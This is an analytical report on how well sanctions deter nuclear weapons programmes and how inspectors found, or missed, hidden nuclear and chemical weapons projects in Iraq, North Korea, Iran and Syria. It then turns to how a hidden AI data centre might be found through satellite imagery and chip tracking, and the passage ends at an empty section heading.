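In the late 1970s the US Congress passed laws requiring the government to cut off aid to countries that took certain steps towards nuclear weapons. The laws made the threat of sanctions more credible because they made it harder for a president to ignore a friendly country's programme. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, tested whether this policy worked. He analysed countries around the world from 1950 to 2000, compiled his own data on American sanctions, and studied the South Korean and Taiwanese weapons programmes in detail.

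Miller found that sanctions since then had been ineffective at stopping programmes already under way, but had deterred other countries from starting one. They deterred the countries that depended most on the United States for their economy or security. Brown University's profile of him, *Nicholas Miller*, reports that nearly a dozen countries started nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980 and only a couple are known to have done so afterwards.

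Miller extended the work in a 2018 book, *Stopping the Bomb*, which Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019) reviewed in *Roundtable XI-9*. Once a programme had begun, sanctions succeeded in only three of 22 cases, but those cases leave out every government that never started because it feared sanctions. The governments that went ahead were mostly those that wanted a bomb badly or had little to lose.

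Counting only the governments that were sanctioned can understate how well sanctions work, because the threat also deters governments from starting programmes. Suppose 100 governments want a bomb. The prospect of sanctions deters 80, and the other 20 start programmes. The United States sanctions all 20, and three give up. The success rate among sanctioned governments is only 15 percent, although sanctions stopped 83 of the 100. Crediting sanctions for every country without a bomb would be the opposite mistake, since many never wanted one. Miller tries to avoid both mistakes by asking whether dependence on the United States made countries less likely to start a programme after the threat became credible.

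South Korea and Taiwan are useful cases because both started their weapons programs before the new laws and probably didn't expect sanctions. The consequences of American pressure were worse than they had planned for, and they gave the programs up. Both also depended on American military protection, so it is hard to know how much trade or aid sanctions would have achieved alone.

The reviewers accepted Miller's main finding but questioned how much of the change American sanctions had caused. Julia Macdonald pointed out that exporters of nuclear technology had begun to restrict sales at about the same time. Matthew Fuhrmann noted that Miller had accounted for each country's membership in the Non-Proliferation Treaty and still found the pattern, but thought his measure of the years after 1976 might also reflect the treaty's wider effects. Andrew Coe argued that the book neglected the Soviet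 Union, which had worked with the United States to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons.

These objections weaken any estimate of how many bombs American sanctions prevented. They do less to weaken the claim that countries dependent on the United States were easier to deter, because the export controls and the treaty also applied to many countries that did not depend on it.

A country also needs to believe that it can avoid sanctions by behaving well. Miller (2019) recommended that sanctions relief after a bargain be prompt and meaningful, and that governments sometimes also lift sanctions imposed for other reasons. If a country would suffer 20 of the 30 units of punishment anyway because of a separate dispute, cheating adds only 10, and the threshold rises from 0.25 to 0.5.

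### North Korea, Libya and Syria

The threat of sanctions seems to have had some effect on North Korea in the early 1990s, even though the country had little trade with the United States to lose and China was unwilling to let the North Korean economy collapse. The American negotiator Robert Gallucci credited the threat with helping to persuade North Korea's leaders to make the decisions Washington wanted. Under a 1994 agreement, North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors.

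The agreement collapsed after the United States accused North Korea in 2002 of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and exploded its first bomb in 2006. The Security Council then imposed sanctions, and by 2017 it had banned most of the country's main exports and capped its oil imports. North Korea had carried out six nuclear tests by then, and it has kept its weapons. It announced the tests itself, so detection was not the problem. The heaviest sanctions came after it had a bomb, too late to deny it the gain from its violation. In March 2024 a Russian veto ended the UN expert panel that monitored whether countries were enforcing the sanctions.

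Libya is the most frequently cited success. In December 2003, Muammar Gaddafi's government announced it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, and American and British teams soon removed its nuclear equipment. Bush administration officials credited the invasion of Iraq. The timing supports this view, because Libya approached Britain in March 2003, as the invasion was about to begin. In October, Western governments also stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, so Gaddafi knew they had found out about his programme.

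Others give more credit to sanctions and diplomacy. In 1999, four years before the invasion of Iraq, Libyan envoys offered to discuss chemical weapons with American officials. Sanctions had held back Libya's oil industry and Gaddafi wanted relief, although the UN had imposed its sanctions over terrorism, especially the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. The nuclear programme had also made little progress, so he was giving up less than a working bomb. Sanctions probably explain why Libya wanted a deal, while the invasion and the seized ship help to explain why it made one in 2003. A single case is not enough to separate these causes with confidence.

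In 2011 rebels overthrew and killed Gaddafi with the help of NATO air strikes. North Korean officials have since cited Libya as a reason to keep their weapons. The episode made it harder to believe later promises to governments that disarm, even though the uprising had nothing to do with Libya's weapons.

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention used a much milder penalty against Syria in 2021, when they suspended its voting rights because Bashar al-Assad's government had repeatedly used toxic gas. According to the Associated Press (2026), this was the first such penalty for any member. Losing a vote mattered little to a government fighting for survival, and the OPCW did not get the access it wanted until after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The new government opened undeclared sites, and in May 2026 the OPCW announced the discovery of dozens of chemical bombs and rockets. Its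 Executive Council restored Syria's voting rights in July.

Assad's government declared 26 locations when Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, but the OPCW has reason to believe there were another 100. Syria's restored vote in the OPCW may encourage the new government to keep cooperating. It is weak evidence that suspension works, because Assad's government never changed course after losing the vote.

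### Sanctions on Iran

Iran has faced nearly every kind of penalty. The Security Council ordered it to suspend enrichment in 2006 and backed the order with several rounds of sanctions over the next four years. Iran kept building centrifuges, going from a few hundred in 2006 to about 19,000 by 2013. In 2012 the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil and the United States pressured other buyers and banks, which roughly halved Iran's oil exports.

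Under a 2015 agreement with six powers, Iran accepted limits on its enrichment and wider inspections in return for relief from most of these sanctions. It could enrich uranium only to 3.67 percent and keep no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium. Sanctions probably helped bring Iran to this agreement, but so did the American decision to accept some enrichment. This fits Coe's argument in the roundtable that inducements work like sanctions in reverse. A threat makes the bomb less valuable, and an offer makes going without it more valuable if the government can get what is offered only by complying.

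The 2015 agreement also included a way around the veto. If a participant complained that Iran had seriously broken its commitments, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia or China could no longer protect Iran by blocking action, which raised *q* in the inequality.

The United States left the agreement in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was staying within the nuclear limits. For Iran this was like a false alarm in Avenhaus's model, since it suffered a penalty for a violation that inspectors had not found. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019 and started enriching uranium to 60 percent in 2021. It chose to do so, but the American withdrawal had removed much of its reason to comply.

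On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States later joined in bombing the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and a nuclear complex at Isfahan. In August, Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of UN sanctions, which took effect at the end of September. Russia and China called this unlawful, so the sanctions returned without the support of two countries that Iran depended on for trade.

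The second war began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei (La Nouvelle Tribune, 2026). In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The referral had little practical force because the old UN sanctions were already back and Russia or China could veto new ones.

### What force did to inspectors' access

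Bombing can deny a violator its gain more directly than sanctions can. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director-general, told the Security Council on 28 October 2026 that the agency had seen no attempt since June 2025 to repair or rebuild the facilities damaged by the strikes. That is fairly good evidence that the strikes stopped work at the plants the agency knew about.

Because of the strikes, inspectors also lost most of their access. In July 2025 Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, which Iranian officials accused of helping to justify the attack. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September 2026 but had not returned to the key enrichment sites since June 2025, according to Hürriyet Daily News. In a report on 13 November 2026, the agency wrote that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material. It still could not account for Iran's stock of uranium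 enriched to 60 percent.

Force can therefore raise *q* but lower *p*. Suppose that before an attack, inspectors have a 70 percent chance of detecting a violation and the chance of effective punishment is 40 percent, so *pq* is 0.28. If the attack raises the chance of punishment to 60 percent but cuts the chance of detection to 40 percent, *pq* falls to 0.24, below the threshold of 0.25 in the earlier example. The attack may also raise the threshold, because a government that has just been attacked may value a bomb more. If *G* doubled to 20, *pq* would have to exceed 0.4.

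A war's effect on inspectors' access depends on how it ends. After a clear defeat in 1991, Iraq accepted inspectors as a condition of the ceasefire. Iran has accepted no such terms. The agency has proposed returning in gradual steps, but on 15 November 2026 Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, ruled out access to the damaged sites until the war was definitively over and Iran's conditions were met. He suggested the request for inspections was probably meant to find out how well American weapons had worked. Iraq's leaders had distrusted inspectors for a similar reason. An accurate report on what survived at Natanz or Fordow would help an attacker choose its next targets.

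## What inspectors have found and what they have missed

Historians can date the start and exposure of five hidden nuclear projects fairly well. Two were in Iran and the others in Iraq, North Korea and Syria. All four countries had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but none was applying the Additional Protocol when its hidden work came to light. The cases therefore mostly show how inspectors did when they had little right to look beyond declared sites.

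### Five hidden nuclear projects

The inspectors' most embarrassing failure was in Iraq. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in June 1981, Saddam Hussein's government secretly began trying to enrich uranium. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, where IAEA inspectors regularly checked reactor fuel in the buildings Iraq had declared and found it in order. American intelligence did little better. The United States had two nuclear sites on its target list when the air war began in January 1991, and inspectors later identified more than 20.

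The ceasefire that ended the 1991 Gulf War gave inspectors the right to go almost anywhere in Iraq, and an Iraqi defector described the equipment they should look for, huge electromagnets used to enrich uranium by separating its isotopes. In June a team near Fallujah photographed trucks driving off with the magnets while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq admitted the enrichment work in July. In September another team found papers on the weapons programme in Baghdad and refused to hand them back, so Iraqi officials kept the team in a car park for four days.

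Inspectors in North Korea found by their own methods that the government had given a false account of its plutonium work. The United States had already watched by satellite as the country built a reactor at Yongbyon, which started up in 1986. In May 1992 the government told the IAEA that it had extracted plutonium from used fuel only once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams. Inspectors took swipe samples, and laboratory dating pointed to at least three rounds of extraction between 1989 and 1991. The United States then showed the agency's board satellite images of two waste sites that North Korea had tried to disguise.

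Samples from that waste might have revealed how much plutonium North Korea had made, but the government refused to let anyone take them. The inspectors had shown that the declaration was false, but they never learned whether the missing plutonium amounted to a few grams or enough for one or two bombs.

Iran had worked on centrifuges in secret since 1985 and began building its enrichment plant at Natanz in about 2000. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, named the site at a press conference in Washington. The group thought the site was a fuel factory. People still dispute whether an intelligence agency supplied the tip. When inspectors visited in February 2003, they found about 160 centrifuges and underground halls with room for some 50,000.

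Building the plant in secret probably broke no rule, because Iran had not yet accepted the revised rule on early design information. But Iran had tested centrifuges with uranium it had not reported, which was a violation. Inspectors established this partly by taking swipe samples at a workshop in Tehran. Although Iranian staff had renovated the workshop first, the samples still contained particles of highly enriched uranium. Iran said that most of the particles had come on second-hand parts. By 2005 the agency had compared the particles with parts from Pakistan and found Iran's explanation largely right.

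Inspectors played no part in exposing the Syrian reactor. In about 2001, Syria began building it with North Korean help near Dair Alzour, in the eastern desert. American analysts had seen the building in satellite images without recognising it as a reactor. In early 2007 Israeli intelligence obtained photographs from inside, which showed a reactor much like North Korea's at Yongbyon. Israeli aircraft destroyed it that September, before it started up. Syria cleared the ruins and put a new building on the spot, but in June 2008 inspectors still found uranium particles there that didn't match anything Syria had declared. The IAEA concluded in 2011 that the destroyed building had very likely been a reactor.

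Western intelligence agencies found Iran's second enrichment plant, Fordow, inside a mountain near the city of Qom. Iran told the IAEA about the plant on 21 September 2009, four days before the American, British and French leaders announced that they knew of it. Iran had probably learned that the agencies had found it. Fordow had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, too few to fuel a power reactor but enough to enrich uranium for about one bomb a year. The IAEA held that this time Iran had a duty to report the plant earlier, because it had accepted the revised rule in 2003 and could not drop it on its own.

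| Project | Work began | Exposed | Who exposed it, and how | Years hidden | State of the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's enrichment programme | About 1982 | 1991 | Inspectors with ceasefire powers, helped by a defector and American intelligence | About 9 | Small amounts of enriched uranium |
| North Korea's undeclared plutonium | About 1989 | 1992–93 | Inspectors, with swipe samples; then American satellite images | About 3 | Possibly enough plutonium for one or two bombs |
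| Natanz | About 2000 | 2002 | An exiled opposition group | About 2 | Under construction |
| Dair Alzour | About 2001 | 2007 | Israeli intelligence, with photographs from inside | About 6 | Nearly finished, not yet running |
| Fordow | By about 2006 | 2009 | Western intelligence agencies | At least 3 | Under construction |

### How the rival views fare

Of the five cases, only North Korea's began with the inspectors' own findings. In Iraq, they uncovered the hidden work only after the country had lost a war and a defector had come forward. In the other three cases, someone else told them where to look. Inspectors therefore have a poor record of finding hidden sites on their own, but they did much better once they knew where to go. Syria and Iran had months to clean up Dair Alzour and the Tehran workshop, and the samples taken there were still inconsistent with their accounts.

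Four of the five projects were discovered before they had produced enough material for a bomb. It is unclear whether the fifth, North Korea's, was. Making the material takes so long that other governments usually had time to act even when discovery was slow.

Sceptics can point to the reactor at Dair Alzour, because reactors are supposed to be among the easier things to recognise. The National Academies relied on waste heat, which appears only when a reactor is running, and this one never ran. It looked like a large plain building in a desert, and analysts had pictures of it for years without recognising it as a reactor.

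Advocates of bans can cite the contrast between Dair Alzour and Natanz. Syria had no nuclear power programme that could explain a secret reactor, so it denied that the building was one. Once others had seen the photographs, there was little left to argue about. Iran admitted that Natanz was an enrichment plant but said it was for civilian fuel, and governments have argued about its purpose for more than 20 years. The American consultants of 1946 expected a ban to make this difference. But Syria's lack of an innocent explanation did not help anyone find the reactor, which stayed hidden about three times as long as Natanz.

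The cases are a bad test of sanctions because the table would not include any government that the risk of punishment deterred. All four governments in it went ahead despite that risk.

### Syria's chemical declaration

Inspectors started from a better position in Syria's chemical weapons case. The government had invited them into the country, they had a list of sites, and officials answered their questions, though often falsely.

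Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack on Eastern Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus. American intelligence estimated that the attack killed more than 1,000 people, according to The Times of Israel's *Syria has started destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials, UN envoy says*. Bashar al-Assad's government denied responsibility, but joined under Russian and American pressure and to avoid American air strikes. It declared 26 sites and about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents. Foreign ships had removed the declared chemicals by mid-2014, and specialists then destroyed them.

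The OPCW's inspectors began to doubt Syria's declaration almost at once. In 2014 the organisation set up a team to check it against samples, documents and interviews. The team found traces of nerve agents in places where Syria had reported none, and Syria amended its declaration several times in response to questions. Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy* counts 26 issues that the OPCW has reported since 2014, seven of which have been resolved. The other 19 may involve substantial quantities of undeclared agents and munitions.

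Later attacks strengthened the inspectors' suspicion. In April 2017 sarin killed dozens of people in Khan Shaykhun, and UN and OPCW investigators held the Syrian government responsible. The government must have either lied in its declaration and kept some sarin, or made more after giving up its stock in 2014. Both would be violations, but the attack did not reveal where any remaining sarin was kept. The many chlorine attacks were even less help in checking the declaration, because Syria could lawfully hold chlorine for industry.

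For years the OPCW had good grounds for thinking Syria's declaration false, much as the IAEA had with North Korea's, but could not say where the missing weapons were. It depended on Assad's officials for visas, safe travel and interviews. No other member state requested a challenge inspection.

After Assad fell in December 2024, the new government promised to cooperate. By January 2026 the OPCW had information about more than 100 further sites that might have been part of the programme, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. Its teams had visited 23 sites over eight trips and found at least two locations that looked like ones Syria should have declared. Most visits had not turned up an undeclared facility, even though the government was helping and the inspectors had leads to follow.

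In May 2026 OPCW experts found dozens of undeclared aerial bombs and rockets, along with equipment and documents. Syria's representative to the organisation, Mohammed Katoub, put the number at more than 70 and said the finds included ingredients for sarin. In June Syria added another production facility to its declaration. In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, the first chemical munitions it had seen destroyed in Syria since 2014. Defence24 notes that these bombs were empty. An empty bomb is much less dangerous than a full one, but the convention still counts it as a chemical weapon if it was designed to carry a chemical agent.

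The inspectors had been right that Assad's government was hiding munitions and that its list of production sites was incomplete. But before 2024 they could not prove how many weapons there were or find where the government kept them.

Syria's new government had reason to help inspectors, because each discovery discredited Assad and won it goodwill abroad, including the return of its vote in the OPCW. Officials who had feared punishment for talking could also now be afraid to withhold information. By October 2026 the government said it had given the OPCW more than 100,000 official documents and access to records and witnesses, according to the Hindustan Times' *Watchdog chief says urgent to find remaining Assad-era chemical weapons*. The OPCW has confirmed the discoveries and praised the cooperation. The IAEA also gained access to undeclared nuclear sites in Syria in August 2026, according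 to UNN's *Syria has begun destroying the remnants of Assad-era chemical arsenal*.

The change of government confirmed that Assad had lied, but inspectors still don't know what remains. They needed 17 months of access to find the first large group of munitions. Some of the sites are in dangerous areas, and some of the people who ran the programme are missing. Syria's state news agency, SANA, reported that in early November 2026 a team identified what was probably more equipment for making or using chemical weapons. Since the search is this slow even with a government that wants it to succeed, it is not surprising that inspectors failed when Assad's government was working against them.

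### The plant at Isfahan

The Iranian government has told inspectors about an enrichment plant, but they do not know where it is.

Iran declared the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant on 12 June 2025, the day the IAEA's board found the country in non-compliance. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but Israel began bombing that morning, as CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) explains. Inspectors have never been inside the plant. The agency wrote in its latest report, of 13 November 2026, that it did not know the plant's exact location or status, or whether the plant held nuclear material. It was "increasingly concerned" that Iran had neither let inspectors in nor shown them the design.

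The best guess is that the plant is in a tunnel complex near the city. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* (2025) takes that view, as do diplomats who spoke to Reuters, though one senior diplomat said its location was still unknown. The IAEA's June report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), says that in February Iran told the agency the plant had been attacked. The agency offered to examine the design in Tehran if a visit was impossible, but by June it still had not examined it. The IAEA would have received the first details earlier if Iran had not stopped applying the revised rule on design information in February 2021.

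The agency has also lost track of Iran's most highly enriched uranium. It estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched up to 60 percent in June 2025. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of this, and the agency calculated the other 8 from information such as the plants' past operating records. Inspectors should normally verify such material every month, according to WDEF's *UN nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to verify whether Iran has suspended all uranium enrichment*. By the November report, they had been unable to do so for 17 months.

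Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director-general, said in March 2026 that the agency believed a significant amount of this uranium was in the Isfahan tunnels. In June he spoke of a "widespread impression" that the stock had not moved, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. The evidence that it has not moved is weak. Satellite images have shown vehicles coming and going at the tunnel entrance, but analysts cannot tell what they carried. In the chemical form in which Iran stored it, the uranium weighs only about 650 kilograms without its containers, less than a small car.

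Even a return visit might not settle the matter. If inspectors got into the tunnels and found 400 kilograms, they would have to decide whether the other 40.9 had leaked or lay under rubble, or whether someone had taken it away. At 60 percent enrichment, that 9 percent shortfall would contain about 25 kilograms of uranium-235, which is one significant quantity and could be enough for a bomb.

The IAEA cannot estimate how large a hidden plant might be, because since February 2021 it has had no access to the workshops where Iran makes and tests centrifuges. It also lost its right to complementary access that month, when Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol. The IAEA's June report lists 13 of Iran's 22 declared nuclear facilities as unharmed by the 2025 attacks. Inspectors have recently visited only one site among these, the Bushehr power plant, so damage cannot explain why they have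 not visited the others.

*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at the board's meeting on 19 November. Iran replies that inspections cannot return to normal while the American president threatens to attack again. Its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said ten days after the meeting that Iran had built underground because of the threat of American and Israeli attacks (*Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, The Times of Israel, 2026). This reason is believable, since both countries have now bombed Iran's plants twice. It also makes a buried building much weaker evidence of a weapons programme than it would be in a country under no threat.

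Satellite images can reveal a hidden site but not always its purpose. In late November 2026, the Institute for Science and International Security announced that Iran was quickly building a fortified facility inside a mountain at Bahjatabad, about halfway between Isfahan and Natanz. Analysts could date the first digging to between 7 and 12 December 2025, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, but they could not say what the facility was for. The institute thought it might be for missiles or other major weapons, and did not rule out a nuclear purpose. Finding out will require access to the site or information from someone who works there.

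In November the US military tried to recruit informants by offering up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme. Iran responded by asking the IAEA to keep what inspectors learn confidential, so the offer may have made inspectors less welcome there.

### What a clean record is worth

Baker finds no known major failure in the three strongest verification systems: IAEA inspection in states with the Additional Protocol, the checks in later missile treaties between Washington and Moscow, and the worldwide sensor network that monitors for nuclear explosions. He counts at most a few known attempts at serious violations under these systems, all of which were detected.

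The nuclear cases above fit his reading, because the protocol was not in use in any of the four countries when outsiders exposed the work. South Korea offers some direct support. It brought the protocol into force in February 2004, and that August it admitted that its scientists had enriched a tiny amount of uranium with lasers in 2000. Inspectors working under the older system had missed this. The government apparently came forward because it now had to declare much more of its research and expected inspectors to check.

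His missile example is weaker support for inspection. He mentions a state that developed a banned type of missile, presumably the Russian cruise missile that the United States declared in 2014 to be a violation of the 1987 treaty. Inspectors had stopped visiting missile sites under that treaty in 2001, so American intelligence deserves the credit for finding it.

A larger difficulty is that the record of failures omits violations nobody has discovered. If five governments cheated and inspectors caught one, the record would show one attempt and one success until somebody exposed the other four. Both a very good system and a very bad one might therefore have a perfect score among known attempts.

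How much the clean record is worth depends on whether missed violations usually come out later in some other way. Let *d* be the chance that the system catches a violation, and *e* the chance that a missed one later becomes public anyway, because a government falls, an official defects or the state tests a bomb. If there have been *N* attempts, the chance of seeing no known failures is

(1 − (1 − *d*)*e*)ᴺ

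For example, suppose states have made five attempts and the system had a 50 percent chance of catching each one. If 80 percent of missed violations come out later, the chance of a clean record, meaning no known misses, is about 8 percent, so a clean record would be good evidence that the system catches more than half. If only 10 percent come out, the same system would have a clean record 77 percent of the time.

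*e* is probably fairly high for large nuclear programmes, because they employ thousands of people for many years and because a state that wants others to fear its bomb eventually has to let them know about it. No state has revealed a finished bomb while the full system of safeguards and Additional Protocol applied to it, which is evidence for Baker's view. *e* may be very low for small projects, or ones that a government abandons early. If Assad had not fallen, the bombs the OPCW found in 2026 might have stayed hidden for much longer.

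The same bias affects any estimate of how quickly hidden work comes to light. The five projects in the table stayed hidden for about 23 years in total, which is roughly one exposure for every four or five years of secret work, or a 22 percent chance a year. If a sixth project ran for 20 years and was never exposed, the total would be 43 years and the chance would fall to about 12 percent. Nobody knows how many projects were never exposed, if any.

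The record can also leave out successes. When one government quietly discovers another's programme and presses it to stop, both may prefer to keep the matter secret. But a government that plans to cheat can refuse the Additional Protocol, as Syria did, or stop applying it, as Iran did in 2006 and again in 2021. This may be why so few states are known to have cheated under it.

Baker also notes that although the older IAEA system repeatedly missed hidden sites, the weapons programmes behind them were all discovered or abandoned before they produced a bomb. This record is less reassuring about whether discovery stops a programme, because North Korea later built a bomb even though its programme had been discovered in time.

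### Whether hiding or finding will get easier

The five nuclear projects in the table came to light between 1991 and 2009, well before modern AI, and newer technology may change how hard such projects are to hide. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, built a simulation to study whether it will favour hiding or detection. The simulation includes tools that help a government build weapons in secret, such as 3D printing of centrifuge parts and AI models that could replace some scarce experts. It also includes tools that help outsiders detect the work, such as better satellites and software that looks for odd patterns in images and trade records.

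The model gives each side a score that changes over time. *P* measures the ability to hide and *D* the ability to detect, and the result is their difference:

relative advantage = *P* − *D*

When this is negative, detection is ahead. Allison and Herzog start *P* at 20 and *D* at 50, which gives detection a 30-point lead. They assume that *P* rises along an S-shaped curve, quickly at first and then more slowly, because companies keep improving general-purpose AI for their own reasons. They assume that *D* rises in steps because governments and agencies tend to adopt new methods only after a crisis. Past reforms support the second assumption. The Additional Protocol followed the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program, and closer tracking of nuclear trade followed the exposure of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist whose network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North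 Korea.

A small version of the model, with invented growth rates, shows how much depends on such choices. If *P* follows an S-curve that levels off at 100, then

*P* = 100 / (1 + 4*e*^(−*rt*))

where *t* is the time in years, *r* sets the speed of growth and *e* is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718. With *r* at 0.3 and *D* fixed at 50, hiding overtakes detection after about 4.6 years. Halving *r* doubles that to about 9.2 years. If *r* stays at 0.3 but a crisis in the first few years pushes *D* up to 65, the crossing comes after about 6.7 years. And if *P* levels off below 50, it never comes.

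A simulation like this can show which assumptions matter most, and whether a policy would help under many of them or only a few. For instance, if detection improves only after failures while hiding improves every year, waiting for the next failure is risky over a wide range of growth rates. The simulation cannot predict whether or when hiding will outpace detection. Allison and Herzog say they do not mean it as a prediction, and that fast progress in AI makes the model's main quantities hard to estimate.

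Other researchers doubt that *P* will rise so fast. Montgomery, whom Allison and Herzog cite, argues that states often struggle to absorb new technology into their nuclear programmes because they lack practical know-how and strong institutions. Allison and Herzog reply that general-purpose AI spreads through ordinary business, so many states will already have people who can use it. If they are right, a weapons programme might need fewer specialists, which would leave fewer people who could defect. Defectors were important in exposing both Iraq's nuclear programme and the Soviet biological one.

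The scores have no natural unit. There is no standard way to convert a 3D-printed centrifuge part or a sharper satellite image into points, so nobody can check whether detection is really at 50 and hiding at 20. Allison and Herzog chose these values to reflect a consensus that detection is well ahead today. Much of that consensus rests on the known cases, so any bias in those cases carries over into the simulation.

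## Whether a hidden AI data centre could be found

No agreement limits AI training yet, so no inspector has had to search for a hidden data centre, and there is no AI case comparable to Natanz or Dair Alzour. The evidence comes from researchers who track data centres and chips for other purposes, and from estimates of what a large data centre needs.

Developers train a leading AI model by using an enormous amount of data to adjust billions of numbers inside it. To finish within a few months, they need tens of thousands of specialised chips running together, which require a great deal of electricity and cooling. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, monitoring this hardware is the most straightforward way to check a limit on advanced AI. Data centres and their power sources are visible, and once a verifier has identified a data centre, an agreement could require its owner to hand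 over records of its use. A state that meant to cheat would try to prevent the verifier from identifying its data centre.

### How much there is to see

Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that 100,000 H100 chips and their surrounding equipment need about 130 megawatts, more than 400 times the power of the centrifuge plant that the National Academies described.

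The same work needs less power every year. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing a chip can do per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year. At that rate, work that takes 130 megawatts today would take about 32 megawatts with chips three years newer, and about 12 with chips five years newer. They also cite an estimate that better training methods cut the computing needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of about 3 a year. If both trends held, the power needed for the same result would fall by a factor of 4.8 a year (1.6 × 3). After two years, the 130 megawatts would fall to about 6, roughly what 5,500 American homes use.

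These trends may not last, and so far the leading developers have used the savings to train larger models instead of building smaller data centres. But a state that only wants to reach a fixed level of ability can wait until a smaller site is enough. An AI agreement could be limited to what outsiders can see, just as the 1963 nuclear test ban left out underground explosions, but each year more of the work it was meant to prevent would fit into smaller data centres.

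### Looking for buildings or following chips

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways to look for hidden data centres. Satellite photographs can show a large hall with its cooling equipment and power lines, and infrared images may show its heat. Electricity records can reveal a heavy load that hardly changes between day and night. Customs data may show where chips went, informants can explain what a building is for, and inspectors can check the site if the host state lets them in. Satellites are attractive mainly because a verifier can use them without the suspected state's permission.

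Scher and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would also monitor buildings but expect better results from tracking the chips. A verifier would record each AI chip as it left the factory, then check where its owner installed it and whether it stayed there. Inspectors could count the chips in a declared data centre and install cameras to detect removals. Future chips might also confirm their rough location by answering coded messages from servers in known places. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the server. The chips would first need better protection against tampering, because anyone who copied a chip's secret key could answer in its place.

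Their main reason for preferring chips is that a state could probably hide small sites. A cluster of 5,000 H100s needs only about 6 megawatts, and a violator might combine many of them if developers learn to train large models across distant sites. By a 2023 estimate, about 500 data centres worldwide had capacities above 10 megawatts, so a 6-megawatt cluster would not stand out.

They also argue that chips are closer than data centres to what an agreement would restrict. More than 80 percent of the electricity that data centres used in 2024 went to work other than AI, so inspectors who visited them all would find no AI chips in most of them. Some would house governments' classified networks, which few governments would let foreigners inspect. AI chips come from fewer than 20 factories, which depend on a handful of companies for memory and machines.

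These are good reasons to start tracking new chips as early as possible. But a verifier would still have to find the millions already sold, either through owners' declarations or by searching.

### What satellite photographs show

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines what an analyst can learn from ordinary satellite photographs of two very large data centres. One is in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, where the company Khazna planned a 100-megawatt site. An image from 14 October 2024 shows disturbed ground, which fits Khazna's announcement the next day that work had begun. On 21 April 2025 the company announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. A verifier could use the same method to check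 a state's claims about a declared site.

The other site, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, was already running. The analyst could identify its main hall, cooling equipment, gas turbines and three electrical substations. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, had used the cooling equipment to estimate the site's power at 200 to 500 megawatts. The published figure is 300 megawatts, so the estimate was correct but very broad. If each H100 chip and its share of the other equipment use 1.3 kilowatts, the estimate corresponds to about 150,000 to 385,000 chips.

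Aerial photographs of Colossus in 2025 also revealed a breach of the rules, showing 35 gas turbines at the site when xAI's permits covered only 15. After residents complained, the company began to remove the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October shows 12.

The analyst knew where both sites were before looking at any images. The federation warns that it may be impossible to find even a very large data centre from scratch, because the main building can look like many others. Cooling and power equipment varies between companies and countries, and some Amazon designs have no clearly visible cooling equipment. Smaller data centres may occupy ordinary commercial buildings. Photographs from above do not show the chips, though images taken during construction may suggest how many rows of racks the owner plans to install.

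Infrared images may eventually help find hidden data centres. In March 2026 the company SatVu launched a satellite that can map heat in squares 3.5 metres across, which is probably fine enough to show a data centre's warm equipment. The federation treats infrared imaging as a subject for future research, so it is not yet a dependable way to find hidden sites. The federation recommends using satellite images as one check among several, as the IAEA does.

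404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that the many small data centres below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of AI computing. These data centres are in the United States, where most of their owners have no reason to hide them from a treaty inspector.

### The smallest site a verifier could find

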